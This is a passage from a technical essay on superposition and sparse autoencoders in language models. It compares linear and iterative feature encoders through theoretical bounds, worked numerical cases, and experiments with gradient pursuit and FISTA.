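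The theorem covers every linear encoder, however well trained, and O'Neill and colleagues say that it extends to encoders with a bias. But it only rules out getting every strength exactly right for every allowed combination. It doesn't establish how large the errors are or how often they occur, and they may be modest. In the plane, if strengths never exceed 1, the encoder $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1+\tfrac14)$ is never wrong by more than a quarter. If features are simply on or off, a suitable threshold on $y_1$ always detects feature 1 correctly, because $y_1$ is at least 0.5 when the feature is on and at most 0 when it is off. In this example, a linear encoder loses the exact strengths and any weak feature that a strong neighbour hides.

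This also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict older, more encouraging results. *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (Rangamani and colleagues, 2018) and *On the Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Autoencoders* (Nguyen, Wong and Hegde, 2019) showed that autoencoders with a single encoding layer can recover sparse codes. As O'Neill and colleagues explain in an appendix, the earlier proofs assume codes drawn at random from some distribution, typically start with weights close to the true dictionary, and guarantee recovery with high probability. An encoder can meet that guarantee and still fail on particular combinations. Iterative and multilayer encoders fall outside the theorem because they refine their estimate after the first linear map, so the limit on rank no longer applies to them.

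*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds a similar division by a different method. It derives a closed-form solution for the SAE, which describes the result of successful training. In general, this solution doesn't fully recover the true features, and some shrink or vanish. But when the true features are extremely sparse, so that they are hardly ever active at the same time, the best solution is unique and recovers all of them. The argument is therefore about how far a language model's features are from that extreme.

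### How many dimensions a linear reading needs

To judge how serious the gap is, we have to allow some error in the reading and ask how many dimensions are needed to stay within it. Garg and colleagues do this for features with strengths between −1 and 1, with at most $k$ active at once.

If the decoder is unrestricted, on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough, by a result from compressed sensing. The standard decoder, basis pursuit, picks the code whose strengths have the smallest total absolute value among all codes that reproduce the activation exactly. With a suitable dictionary, this is the true code for every allowed combination of features.

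If the decoder has to be linear, Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of $k^2\log m$ dimensions are sufficient, and that at least on the order of

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

are necessary. The two expressions differ by little more than the factor $\log k$. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions that a nonlinear decoder needs and roughly quadruples what a linear one needs.

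The upper bound can be proved by choosing the feature directions at random and using each one as its own reading direction. With enough dimensions, these directions are so nearly perpendicular that no two overlap by more than $\epsilon/k$. At most $k$ other features are active, and each adds at most $\epsilon/k$ to the reading, so the total error is at most $\epsilon$. The number of dimensions needed grows with both $k^2$ and $1/\epsilon^2$.

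The lower bound is harder to prove, because it has to hold for every choice of reading directions, including ones that tilt away from their neighbours. The proof again uses a table with one row and one column per feature, where each entry is the response of one feature's reading to another feature. The diagonal entries are close to 1, and the rank is at most $d$. A 2003 result by Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If $d$ is too small, some pair of features must therefore interfere by more than $\epsilon/k$, and the same holds within any sufficiently large subset of the features. Turán's theorem, which limits how many links a network can have without containing a fully connected group of a given size, then implies that at least $2k$ other features interfere this much with some single feature. At least $k$ of these push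 its reading in the same direction, and an input that activates those $k$ together produces an error larger than $\epsilon$.

An SAE's encoder also has a bias and a nonlinearity, and one might hope that these rescue it. Garg and colleagues show that they hardly do. They consider features that are only on or off, and ask merely that each reading lie above a threshold when its feature is on and below it otherwise. The same lower bound applies. An increasing activation function can't change the order of two readings, so if the reading with a bias and a ReLU separates the two cases, the linear reading inside it already did. (This covers encoders that treat each feature separately. A TopK encoder compares features with one another, which amounts to a threshold that moves with the input.)

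One well-known case seems to contradict this, because a ReLU helps enormously on average, though not in the worst case. Two features are stored on a single line, pointing in opposite directions, so the activation is the first feature's strength minus the second's. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, reports that as the features become sparser, a decoder with a ReLU reads both almost perfectly, whereas every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The ReLU removes the negative readings that the opposite feature causes, but it can't help when both features are active and cancel out. If each is active one time in a thousand, independently, both are active only one time in a million, which barely affects an average over inputs but still counts as a failure in a worst-case bound.

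Shi and colleagues conclude that a bound in this field depends on which decoders it allows, how the features' strengths are distributed and how much error it permits. Bounds that seem to conflict often differ in these assumptions, as they do in the next disagreement.

### Worst-case inputs and typical inputs

The quadratic bound holds even for the most damaging combination of features. Enrico Vompa replies in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that a network mostly has to handle ordinary combinations, which can be read linearly with far fewer dimensions.

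The reason is cancellation. With random directions, each active feature adds a small amount of interference to the reading of any other, and the amounts are as likely to be negative as positive. A hundred such terms don't add up to a hundred times the size of one. They behave like a random walk and reach about ten times that size. If the other active features have strengths $x_j$, the interference has a standard deviation of at most

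$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j x_j^2}{d}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

and large deviations are about as rare as in a bell curve. Vompa fixes the set of active features, draws the directions at random, and adds up the small probabilities that any one of the $m$ readings is off by more than $\epsilon$. Without other noise, the total stays below a chosen failure probability $\delta$ if

$$d\;\ge\;\frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

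For fixed $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, this grows as $k\log m$. The dependence on $k$ is linear, as in compressed sensing, even though the decoder only takes inner products. The guarantee is weaker than in compressed sensing, where basis pursuit returns the exact strengths for every combination at once. Here the strengths can be off by up to $\epsilon$, and decoding can fail for some combinations.

Vompa also ran simulations with up to 24 active features, 4,096 features in total and 512 dimensions, using 40,000 trials for each setting. As failures became rare, the observed failure rates approached those predicted from the bell curve. But the dictionaries were random, and he calls the connection to how language models work speculative.

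The two results are compatible. Garg and colleagues' lower bound means that in too few dimensions some combination of features makes the linear reading fail, but Vompa shows that with random directions few combinations do. Which result matters more for interpretability depends on whether a model's input text tends to activate those combinations.

### One million features in 4,096 dimensions

A worked case gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose a layer stores a million features in 4,096 dimensions, which *Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives as a typical width for a transformer. The directions are random, 100 features are active, and each has strength 1. We read every feature with its own direction. (Other reading directions would not do much better. With 244 features per dimension, interference comes from all sides about equally, which leaves no good direction in which to tilt.)

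For an absent feature, the reading averages 0, and interference gives it a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100/4096}$, or 0.156. For a present feature, the reading averages 1 with almost the same spread. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases well for any single feature. An absent feature exceeds it only when the interference is more than 3.2 standard deviations above zero, which happens about 7 times in 10,000. But there are 999,900 absent features, so about 690 of them exceed the threshold, and the encoder marks nearly 800 features as active when only 100 are.

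Raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts false alarms to about 4, because an inactive feature's reading must now reach 4.5 standard deviations to cross it. However, about 3 of the 100 active features now fall below the threshold. A TopK encoder that keeps the 100 largest readings would do about as well, with about 97 of its choices correct.

The number of active features matters even more. At $k=20$, the standard deviation falls to 0.070, so a threshold of 0.5 lies more than seven standard deviations from the mean of either group. Errors become negligible, with about one false alarm in two million activations.

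| Active features | Standard deviation | Threshold | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.070 | 0.5 | almost none | almost none |
| 50 | 0.110 | 0.5 | 3 | almost none |
| 50 | 0.110 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.5 | 690 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.7 | 4 | 3 |
| 200 | 0.221 | 0.85 | 60 | 50 |

These are averages per activation. As the number of active features rises from 50 to 200, the linear reading goes from nearly perfect to wrong about a quarter of the time, even with a sensible threshold.

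This case favours the linear encoder because it gives every feature the same strength, and real features vary. With 100 features at strength 1 and the threshold at 0.7, a further feature at strength 0.5 would pass only about one time in ten. Lowering the threshold to catch it would let in hundreds of false alarms. An iterative method faces less of this trade-off, because accounting for the strong features removes their interference and makes the weak ones easier to detect. Interference also distorts the strengths that a linear encoder reports, so a typical reading of 1 is off by about 0.16.

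In the same layer, the worst case is far worse than the typical one. For any given feature, consider what happens when the 100 others whose directions overlap with it most are active. Each overlaps by only about 0.06, but the overlaps all have the same sign, so they add up to a reading of about 6 for a feature that is absent. That is some 40 times the usual standard deviation, and no threshold would help. If features became active at random, the chance of this combination would be negligible.

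Features in text do not become active at random, though. Related features tend to occur together and to have similar directions, and the assumption of random directions is weakest here. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference between correlated features can help, rather than bringing real text closer to the worst case. They trained an autoencoder to compress a record of which of 10,000 common words occurred in passages from Wikipedia, so they knew the true features. The autoencoder gave related words related directions. "December" therefore contributed to the reading for "Christmas", and this interference was correct more often than not because the two words often occur together.

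Prieto and colleagues explain this with a limiting case. If the features are so correlated that their strengths vary in no more independent ways than there are dimensions, a linear map can recover them all exactly, even though they outnumber the dimensions. Real text only approximates this. In their experiments, the autoencoder relied on such correlations most when its compressed layer was small or when training penalised large weights, and it still used a ReLU to remove the remaining false readings.

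Correlation therefore makes linear reading more accurate on average, but it does so by letting the encoder infer a feature from others that usually occur with it. A passage about December with no Christmas in it will still raise the reading for "Christmas". Vompa makes a related point about "Christmas in July", an unusual combination that a reader has to recover without help from the features that usually occur together. An iterative method should have the clearest advantage on such inputs, but they are rare enough that an average over ordinary text would hardly show it.

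### What the estimates say about real models

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* uses the same figures, a million features with 100 active, to argue that linear reading is not enough. It estimates that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A width of 4,096 would be more than enough for nonlinear recovery but far too small for linear recovery.

The estimates come from putting $m$ and $k$ into $k\log(m/k)$ and $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac mk$ and treating the unknown constant in front of each as 1. Klindt and colleagues also say they omit constant factors when they plot the boundary of recoverability for the widths of word2vec, CLIP and an early Llama model. This is fairly safe for the nonlinear estimate, since the constant could be as large as 4 and the features would still fit. It is less safe for the linear estimate, which is a worst-case bound and, in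 the version for real-valued strengths, requires $\epsilon$ to exceed $\sqrt5\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt m$. At these values that is 2.24, more than twice the largest strength a feature can have. Garg and colleagues consider this condition unimportant because they have in mind values of $k$ around the logarithm of $m$, which is about 14 here. They state the version for on-off features for any $k$ below $\sqrt m$, or 1,000, so it covers this case, but again with an unknown constant.

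Constants can change whether linear reading appears to fit. Without its constants, Vompa's bound for typical inputs would be $k\ln m$, or about 1,400 dimensions, and linear reading would seem to fit easily. With them, the bound is about 15,300 dimensions if every reading must be within 0.5 of the truth with 99% probability. The construction behind the worst-case upper bound would need about 2.2 million dimensions, enough to give each feature its own.

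A more informative comparison is how many of the million features could be active at once under each standard, with the width fixed at 4,096.

| Standard | Active features |
|---|---|
| Linear reading, error below 0.5 on every combination | 4 |
| Linear reading, error below 0.5 with 99% probability | 26 |
| Linear reading, about 3% of active features missed and a similar number of false alarms | 100 |
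| Nonlinear recovery, exact, if the constant is 1 | 540 |

The proofs guarantee the values in the first two rows for random directions, so the true limits may be higher. The third row comes from the worked case, and the accuracy of the last depends on its assumption about the constant.

These figures suggest that linear reading works with 100 active features if a few errors per token are acceptable, but that it can be guaranteed to work on every input only for the sparsest representations. An interpretability researcher looking for the main topics of a passage can probably tolerate the errors. They are a much bigger problem for a researcher searching a million features for a single rare and weak one, such as a sign of deception, because false alarms will often outnumber true detections.

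Nobody knows the value of $k$ for a real language model. Researchers set the number of features an SAE activates through the sparsity penalty or the cap, so that number doesn't measure $k$. The SAE that O'Neill and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, used about 36 features per token. If the network had that many features active at equal strength in random directions, interference would be as strong as with 190 active features at a width of 4,096, well into the range where linear reading goes wrong. If the true number were about 12, the errors would be small enough that an encoder with more steps would have little to correct.

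## Whether the network itself can read only linearly

The 2023 argument holds only if a network can read features no better than an SAE's encoder can. This is nearly true for a single step of computation, because every component of a transformer reads its input through a linear map. But a language model takes many steps, and later layers can process the output of earlier ones.

### How a layer takes in an activation

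A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery*, write an MLP layer as

$$h \;\mapsto\; h + W_2\,\sigma(W_1h+b)$$

where $h$ is the token's vector and $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Each neuron reads $h$ as a ReLU encoder reads an activation for one feature, with a row of $W_1$ as its reading direction. The neuron's output depends on the activation only through one inner product, so two activations with the same inner product have the same effect on it.

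An attention head moves information between tokens. It uses three matrices, for queries ($Q$), keys ($K$) and values ($V$). A score, $(Kh_i)\cdot(Qh_j)$, determines how much token $j$ takes from token $i$. Suppose both vectors are sums of features, with strengths $f_a$ on token $i$ and $g_b$ on token $j$. Leaving out the offsets, the score is

$$\sum_a\sum_b f_a\,g_b\,(Kd_a)\cdot(Qd_b)$$

An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, each of which is a linear function of one token's vector $h_i$. These linear maps are also narrow, since queries and keys usually have only 64 or 128 entries. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the vectors $Vh_i$. For fixed weights, this output is linear in each $h_i$.

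Real transformers rescale the residual vector before each layer, but as *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* points out, rescaling multiplies a feature's own signal and the interference by the same factor, so it doesn't make the feature easier to tell apart from its neighbours. Many recent models also have gated MLPs, in which a neuron multiplies one linear reading by a nonlinear function of another. A row of an SAE's encoder can't compute such a product, so these neurons are slightly more powerful than it is.

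The linear view is close to correct for the next component. A neuron can respond to one feature and ignore the rest only if that feature is linearly accessible, and the limits on linear reading apply to the neuron as much as to the SAE.

### What NP-hardness rules out

The NP-hardness that Bricken and colleagues cited as a limit on the network concerns the worst case over all dictionaries. The problem can be easy for particular dictionaries, and a network's dictionary is not arbitrary, because training shapes it together with the weights that read it.

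For well-behaved dictionaries, basis pursuit finds the sparsest code in polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Vompa cites a condition from Emmanuel Candès (2008) under which basis pursuit recovers the exact code for every combination of at most $k$ features, or a nearly exact code if the activation is slightly noisy. The condition, a form of the restricted isometry property, is that multiplying a code with at most $2k$ active features by the dictionary changes its squared length by no more than a fraction $\sqrt2-1$, or about 41%.

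This condition is hard to meet, because a single pair of features whose directions have an inner product above 0.41 breaks it for the whole dictionary. If the inner product is $c$ and the features have strengths 1 and −1, the code has squared length 2 and the activation has squared length $2-2c$, so the squared length shrinks by a fraction $c$. Language models probably have many pairs above 0.41, since SAEs find groups of related features with similar directions. Basis pursuit may still work well on these dictionaries, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

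A polynomial-time algorithm may also need more steps than a network has layers, so NP-hardness is weak evidence either way about what a network can read. That depends on how many rounds of correction its layers can carry out and how many features each round can cover.

### Reading over several layers

O'Neill and colleagues' objection that linear encoders are too restrictive is strongest when applied to the layers after an activation.

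In the plane with three directions at 120 degrees, one hidden layer was enough to read feature 1 exactly. A transformer can do this across two MLP layers. Two neurons in the first layer add $|y_2|$ to the residual stream in an unused direction, and a neuron in the second layer combines it with $y_1$, which is still in the stream.

This takes only three neurons and a spare direction for one feature, but doing it for every feature would take too many of both. ISTA needs a separate threshold and a separate estimate for each feature. In the earlier example of a layer with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the MLP would typically have about four times as many neurons as dimensions, or 16,384, so fewer than 2% of the features could have their own threshold. The residual stream doesn't have enough dimensions to store a million estimates separately either. So a network can't run ISTA over its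 whole dictionary in the obvious way. It could correct the readings of a few thousand features for which mistakes matter a lot, or it could keep the estimates themselves in superposition.

The number of steps left to process an activation also depends on its layer. O'Neill and colleagues trained their encoders on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, so about three layers remained. After the last layer, only a rescaling and the linear map to token scores remain. We should therefore expect a linear encoder to match the network's reading more closely near the end of the network than in the middle.

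A deep network can also combine readings from many tokens, because an attention head can average over them, while an SAE encodes each token's activation separately. Suppose a feature for legal text is active on all 100 tokens of a passage while the other active features change from token to token. With 100 features active in 4,096 dimensions, interference gave a single reading a standard deviation of 0.156. If the interference were independent from token to token, averaging 100 readings would reduce this to 0.016. Real passages repeat themselves, so the gain would be smaller. Still, using only linear readings, the network could reliably detect a weak feature that persists through a passage, even if an SAE misses it on most of the tokens.

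### Transformers that solve sparse recovery problems

Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run a learned version of ISTA, one round per layer. Vompa relies on this result to argue that language models can store features in denser superposition than an SAE can read. But the result is about a different problem.

Liu and colleagues study a problem in which the prompt contains $N$ examples, each with a vector $x_i$ of $d$ entries and a label $y_i=x_i\cdot\beta$, where $\beta$ is a hidden vector with only $S$ nonzero entries. The transformer has to predict the label of a new vector. There are fewer examples than entries in $\beta$, so the transformer can succeed only by exploiting the sparsity of $\beta$.

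The proof constructs suitable weights by hand. Each token's vector has $2d+2$ entries, which hold $x_i$, the label, the current estimate of $\beta$ and a marker. In each layer:

1. Four attention heads compare the labels with what the current estimate predicts, and shift the estimate to reduce the errors.
2. A fixed matrix, different for each layer, scales this shift. It contains approximate information about the curvature of the problem, which makes each round more effective than a round of ordinary ISTA.
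3. The MLP applies the threshold, moving every entry towards zero and setting the small ones to zero.

With these weights, each layer multiplies the error bound by the same factor, which is less than 1, so the bound shrinks exponentially with depth. The general guarantee for ISTA improves much more slowly.

This construction has an entry for every component of the sparse vector, which a language model lacks when it decodes a crowded activation. To have the same for a million features, the model would need a residual stream with more than a million dimensions, and then it would not need superposition. The prompt also spreads the measurements over many tokens, each with its own $x_i$, whereas an activation provides all its measurements in one vector and the network has to store the dictionary in its weights.

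The theorem also requires many examples. The number is proportional to $(4S-2)^2$ times a logarithmic term, so it grows with the square of the number of nonzero entries. Garg and colleagues found the same growth for linear reading in the worst case, whereas nonlinear recovery is attractive because of its slower growth. The theorem therefore shows that extra layers give a much more accurate answer than a single linear step, but not that they can handle denser superposition, so Vompa's conclusion doesn't follow from this proof, though it may be true.

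A proof that suitable weights exist also leaves open whether training finds them. Liu and colleagues trained two 12-layer transformers on problems with 20 entries in $\beta$, three of them nonzero, and ten examples per prompt. One was a small model built to the theorem's specification, with a width of 42, and the other was a GPT-2 model with a width of 256. When the vectors $x_i$ changed from prompt to prompt, both predicted the labels better than 12 rounds of ISTA and better than the learned algorithm in the theorem. The trained transformers clearly learned to exploit sparsity. But the comparison is of prediction errors, and a low error doesn't reveal the algorithm that produced it. (With such a small number of examples, these experiments probably also lie outside the range that the theorem covers, since $8(4S-2)^2$ is already 800 for $S=3$.)

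Liu and colleagues cite Fu and colleagues (2023), who found in experiments that transformers learn an algorithm resembling Newton's method, another iterative procedure, when they solve problems from examples in the prompt. If so, training can produce layers that successively improve an estimate, though in this case they estimate the answer to a problem in the prompt, not the features in an activation.

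Vompa hypothesizes that successive layers of a language model refine estimates of the features in the residual stream, but he writes that the extent to which language models do this "remains unknown".

### Computing with features in superposition

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, ask more directly how a layer could compute with more features than it has neurons. They study features that are either present (1) or absent (0). Like Garg and colleagues, they require the linear readings to be accurate to within a small error on every input.

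They considered requiring only that a threshold on the reading separate inputs with the feature from inputs without it, but rejected this weaker requirement because such features are hard to combine. Suppose the readings of two features lie between 0.51 and 10 when the features are present, and between −10 and 0.49 when they are absent. A threshold of 0.5 detects each feature perfectly. But a neuron that adds the two readings can't detect when both are present, because the sum may be as low as 1.02 with both features and as high as 10.49 with only one. Additional neurons can sharpen the readings if the gap between present and absent is wide enough. Hänni and colleagues prove that the gap can be so small that even a full MLP layer doesn't make the combination linearly separable.

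This is a reason why networks might keep features linearly readable and the reading errors small, but it is not evidence that they do. Hänni and colleagues chose the definition, and they acknowledge that a full account of a real network might include non-linear features.

Their main example is a layer that computes, for every pair of $m$ features, whether both are present. Using a separate neuron for each pair, computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(b_1+b_2-1)$, would take about $m^2/2$ neurons. Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and sets its bias so that it fires when at least two of them are present. A later layer estimates whether features 1 and 2 are both present by averaging the neurons connected to both. Other active features disturb some of these neurons, but the average stays close to the correct value if few features are active. When the inputs are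 themselves in superposition, each neuron's input weights are the sum of the reading directions for its subset.

An MLP layer has far too few neurons to give each SAE feature its own. The construction shows that it doesn't need to, because its neurons can read mixtures of features that a later layer separates. In a network built this way, every feature would be linearly accessible, but no neuron's weights would match a row of the SAE's encoder. Searching the network's weights for those rows would therefore fail, even if the network used every feature.

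Hänni and colleagues also prove that a layer with random weights makes all these pairs linearly readable, so the combinations can be read before the network has been trained to use them.

#### Removing interference

Small reading errors can grow exponentially from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the computing layers with error-correction layers, which reduce the interference between features. A network of width $d$ can then emulate a deep circuit with about $d^{1.5}$ features at each stage, ignoring logarithmic factors. At a width of 4,096, that would be about 260,000 features.

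A layer can clean up more features than it has neurons, as Adler and Shavit (2024) show with a construction in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Each feature writes a 1 to a small random set of neurons, and the linear reading of a feature is the average over its set. Because the sets overlap, absent features get small false readings. Multiplying the reading matrix by the matrix that writes the features back gives a single square matrix, with one row and one column per neuron, so the network never has to compute the readings individually. The false readings leave a small error on each neuron. If that error is less than a quarter, a few steps with biases and ReLUs can reset every value below a half to 0 and every value near 1 to exactly 1. These thresholds apply to neurons rather than features, so the layer needs only as many thresholds as it has neurons.

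The size of the error determines how wide the layer must be. Let each feature write to a fraction $p$ of the neurons. One active feature then causes an average false reading of about $p$ in each of the $m$ others, and a fraction $p$ of those features write to any given neuron. With $v$ active features, the error on a neuron is about

$$v\,p^2\,m$$

With a million features, two active at once and 14 neurons for each feature, keeping this below a quarter takes about 40,000 neurons. That is far fewer than a million, but about ten times the width of the layer in our worked case. In general, the width this construction needs grows as $\sqrt m\,\log m$.

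In both constructions, correction works because the interference is already small. Correction makes the values of linearly readable features more accurate, but it doesn't recover features that a linear reading misses. An SAE's encoder could in principle detect every feature in such a network, though its estimates of their strengths would be noisier than the values the network goes on to use. This is a milder failure than the one critics of linear encoders have in mind.

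The constructions also assume that very few features are active. The width in Hänni and colleagues' theorem is about $m^{2/3}s^2$, where $s$ is the number of active features. For a million features, this is smaller than $m$ only if $s$ is below 10, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Adler and Shavit's main construction allows two active features, and their extension to $v$ active features multiplies the required network size by a factor that includes $v2^v$, which is about 10,000 for $v=10$. Linear reading was nearly perfect at a width of 4,096 even with 20 active features, so the constructions apply where the linear encoder already works well. We can't infer from them what a trained network does with 100 active features, when interference becomes serious.

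#### A limit on computation

Adler and Shavit also prove a limit that holds however the network reads. A layer that rearranges $m$ features into some fixed order needs different weights for each of the $m!$ possible orders, so its weights must hold at least $\log_2(m!)$ bits, which grows as $m\log m$. A layer with $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the layer can handle at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. For 4,096 neurons that is about 2 million, taking the unknown constant as 1.

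The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, so a network could store more features than any layer of the same width could compute with, even with unlimited nonlinear processing. This supports the 2023 worry in a different form. If an iterative method extracted hundreds of millions of features from such a layer, the next layer could use at most a small fraction of them in this kind of computation, because it would have too few weights. The same objection would apply to a linear encoder with an equally large dictionary.

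#### Evidence from trained networks

Some of these mechanisms have also arisen through training. For many of the pairs it computes, Adler and Shavit's construction routes both input features to a set of neurons assigned to that pair. They report that Adler, Dan Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards combinatorial interpretability of neural computation*, found the same arrangement in small networks after ordinary training. These networks are very different from language models, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the construction as a mathematical curiosity.

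For language models, Hänni and colleagues cite Heimersheim and Mendel (2023), who found plateaus around the activations that occur in GPT-2 Small. Within a plateau, a small change to the activation barely affects the output, as would happen if the network removed small errors. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for error correction, which seems right, because insensitivity to small changes could have other causes. If the network does correct errors, its later layers discard some of the interference that distorts the strengths an SAE computes.

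### Influence without decoding

So far, reading a feature has meant recovering its strength. But a feature can affect a later layer even if nothing in the network recovers its strength, because a linear map responds to everything in the activation.

In the earlier example of three directions in the plane, suppose that the score of some token is $y_1$. With feature 1 at 0.4 and feature 2 at 1, the score is −0.1. If feature 1 rises to 0.6, the score rises to 0.1. No part of the model has computed how strong feature 1 is, and the score would have risen by the same amount if feature 2 had fallen by 0.4 instead.

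Garg and colleagues likewise note that linear representation alone lets a researcher alter a model's behaviour by changing its activations along a direction.

Deep transformers have many routes for this kind of influence. The residual stream carries each feature direction forward, since layers add to the stream, and a linear map turns the last layer's output into token scores. An attention head can also copy a feature to another token without detecting it. The head's value matrix maps the direction $d_a$ to $Vd_a$, and the attention weight scales the feature's strength at the new token. That weight may depend on a different feature of the source token.

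In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, this kind of influence is nearly all there is, because no further layer follows the decomposed activations. Let $W_{\text{out}}$ be the MLP's output weights and $U$ the matrix that produces the token scores. Apart from a rescaling, feature $i$ adds

$$f_i\,U\,W_{\text{out}}\,d_i$$

to the scores. If matching pursuit found a direction that really does make up part of these activations, but that no linear encoder could detect, the feature would still shift the token scores through this expression. So it would be wrong to say that the model has no access to it, if access just means influence.

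However, the influence would not be selective. For a token's score to respond to feature $i$ alone, the weights behind that score must have an inner product of about 1 with $d_i$ and about 0 with every other feature direction. Those weights would be a linear reading of feature $i$. If no accurate linear reading exists, every score that the feature raises also responds to other features, and on some inputs those responses will be large. The softmax that turns scores into probabilities adds one nonlinear step, which compares scores much as a TopK encoder compares features. The one-layer model therefore fits the 2023 premise well, provided "access" means a response to only one feature. A deeper model can avoid this restriction by using a layer or two to separate the feature from its neighbours before the token scores depend on it.

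## What happens when the encoder is made stronger

If the later layers of a deep network correct some interference, an SAE with a linear encoder may miss features that the network can read, and a stronger encoder should find some of them. Some researchers have tested stronger encoders by keeping a trained SAE's dictionary and changing only how they compute the codes. Others have trained a new dictionary together with the stronger encoder, so an improvement could come from the directions, the codes or both.

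### New codes from an old dictionary

Lewis Smith kept the dictionary in the experiments he reported in Google DeepMind's 2024 update. He discarded the SAE's encoder and computed the codes with gradient pursuit. Like matching pursuit, this method adds one feature per round, but it then also adjusts the strengths of the features it chose earlier. If $g_i$ is the inner product of the residual $r$ with chosen feature $i$, the adjustment moves the reconstruction along $c=\sum_i g_i d_i$ by a step of

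$$\alpha=\frac{c\cdot r}{c\cdot c}$$

This step size minimises the remaining error, $\|r-\alpha c\|^2$. Smith's version also resets any negative strength to zero.

He judged the codes by loss recovered, which measures how well the model predicts the next token when reconstructions replace the original activations. A score of 100% means that the predictions are as good as before, and 0% means that they are as bad as when zeros replace the activations. For one SAE on GPT-2 XL, the reconstructions raised the prediction loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while zeros raised it above 10, so the loss recovered was about 97.5%.

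Smith's main experiment used the MLP activations of a one-layer model and several SAEs with different sparsity penalties. With the same number of active features, gradient pursuit generally recovered significantly more of the loss than the SAEs' own encoders did. He saw similar results in larger models and elsewhere in the network. Gradient pursuit did very badly with a random dictionary of the same size, so the directions the SAE had learned mattered a great deal.

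The best dictionary came from an SAE that used 99 features per token on average. It beat the dictionaries of sparser SAEs even when gradient pursuit could use only about 20 features. Smith reached a similar conclusion with the linear encoder by keeping only its largest values. Our earlier calculation of when a feature lowers the loss suggests one reason. A feature of strength 1 lowers the loss only if it has fewer than about 82 false activations for every 100 correct ones when the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.1, and fewer than about 33 when $\lambda$ is 0.5. A heavier penalty therefore removes more of the features that a linear encoder detects imperfectly, and no later method can use a direction that is missing from the dictionary.

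Smith also compared the two methods on a single feature, which he chose arbitrarily after checking that it was interpretable. The strengths the two methods gave were highly correlated on tokens where the feature was strong, but barely correlated where it was weak. More generally, the methods tended to differ in which features they chose to activate weakly. Smith inspected a few features by hand and found no obvious difference in interpretability, but he did not know whether the weak activations were mostly noise or real features that the two methods detect differently.

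The comparison at equal sparsity also somewhat favours gradient pursuit, as Smith acknowledges. SAE encoders produce many tiny activations that add to the count of active features but do little for the reconstruction, whereas gradient pursuit usually gives each feature it activates a substantial strength.

One reader of the update suspected that gradient pursuit mostly relearns the encoder and improves the reconstruction only through uninterpretable adjustments to weak feature strengths. If so, rounding small strengths down to zero would remove its advantage. The team replied that they had already tried similar controls. In one, they let the encoder choose the features and optimised only the strengths. In another, they rescaled the encoder's strengths to undo shrinkage. Gradient pursuit consistently beat both, so at least part of its advantage comes from choosing different features.

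The plane with three directions at 120 degrees shows how this can happen. When a strong feature 2 causes a single reading to miss a weak feature 1, adjusting feature 2's strength cannot add feature 1, but gradient pursuit adds it in the second round.

Smith worried less about "too strong" methods here because an SAE had learned the directions, but that reason doesn't apply to which tokens each feature is active on. Suppose a linear encoder can detect a feature on most tokens but not on a few where strong neighbours hide it. Gradient pursuit may activate the feature on those few tokens too, which again raises the original question of whether the network also detects it there. The two methods disagree on the tokens with weak activations. In reply, the team called the theoretical argument that networks can't read features iteratively fairly reasonable, but said nobody had shown them empirical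 evidence for or against it.

### Whether the dictionary or the encoder is at fault

We can't use loss recovered to check whether a code is correct, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. In synthetic data, the true features are known. O'Neill and colleagues score codes on such data by their mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They pair each learned feature with a true feature, one to one, so that the strengths of the paired features correlate as closely as possible. The MCC is the average of these correlations, and it equals 1 for a perfect code.

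Their main problem is the one with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active. They ran it under three conditions:

- When the training data included the true codes, an MLP encoder with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than a linear encoder. The gap was larger still with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.
- When the methods received the true dictionary but not the codes, the MLP encoder scored nearly 10% higher than the linear one. Iterative optimisation, starting from the SAE's code, did best of all.
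- When the methods had to learn everything, full sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the others. The SAE, the MLP encoder and iterative optimisation on the SAE's dictionary ended up close together.

Iterative optimisation was the best method on the true dictionary but made little difference on the one the SAE had learned. O'Neill and colleagues note that they did not use matching pursuit for this test and may have underestimated what it could do.

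*Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests the same pattern with up to 10,000 features and with new combinations in the test data. The first feature occurs with only one half of the remaining features in training and only with the other half in the test. The iterative method is FISTA, a faster version of ISTA. With the true dictionary, FISTA reaches an MCC of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones, at every size. The activations therefore contain enough information to recover the features.

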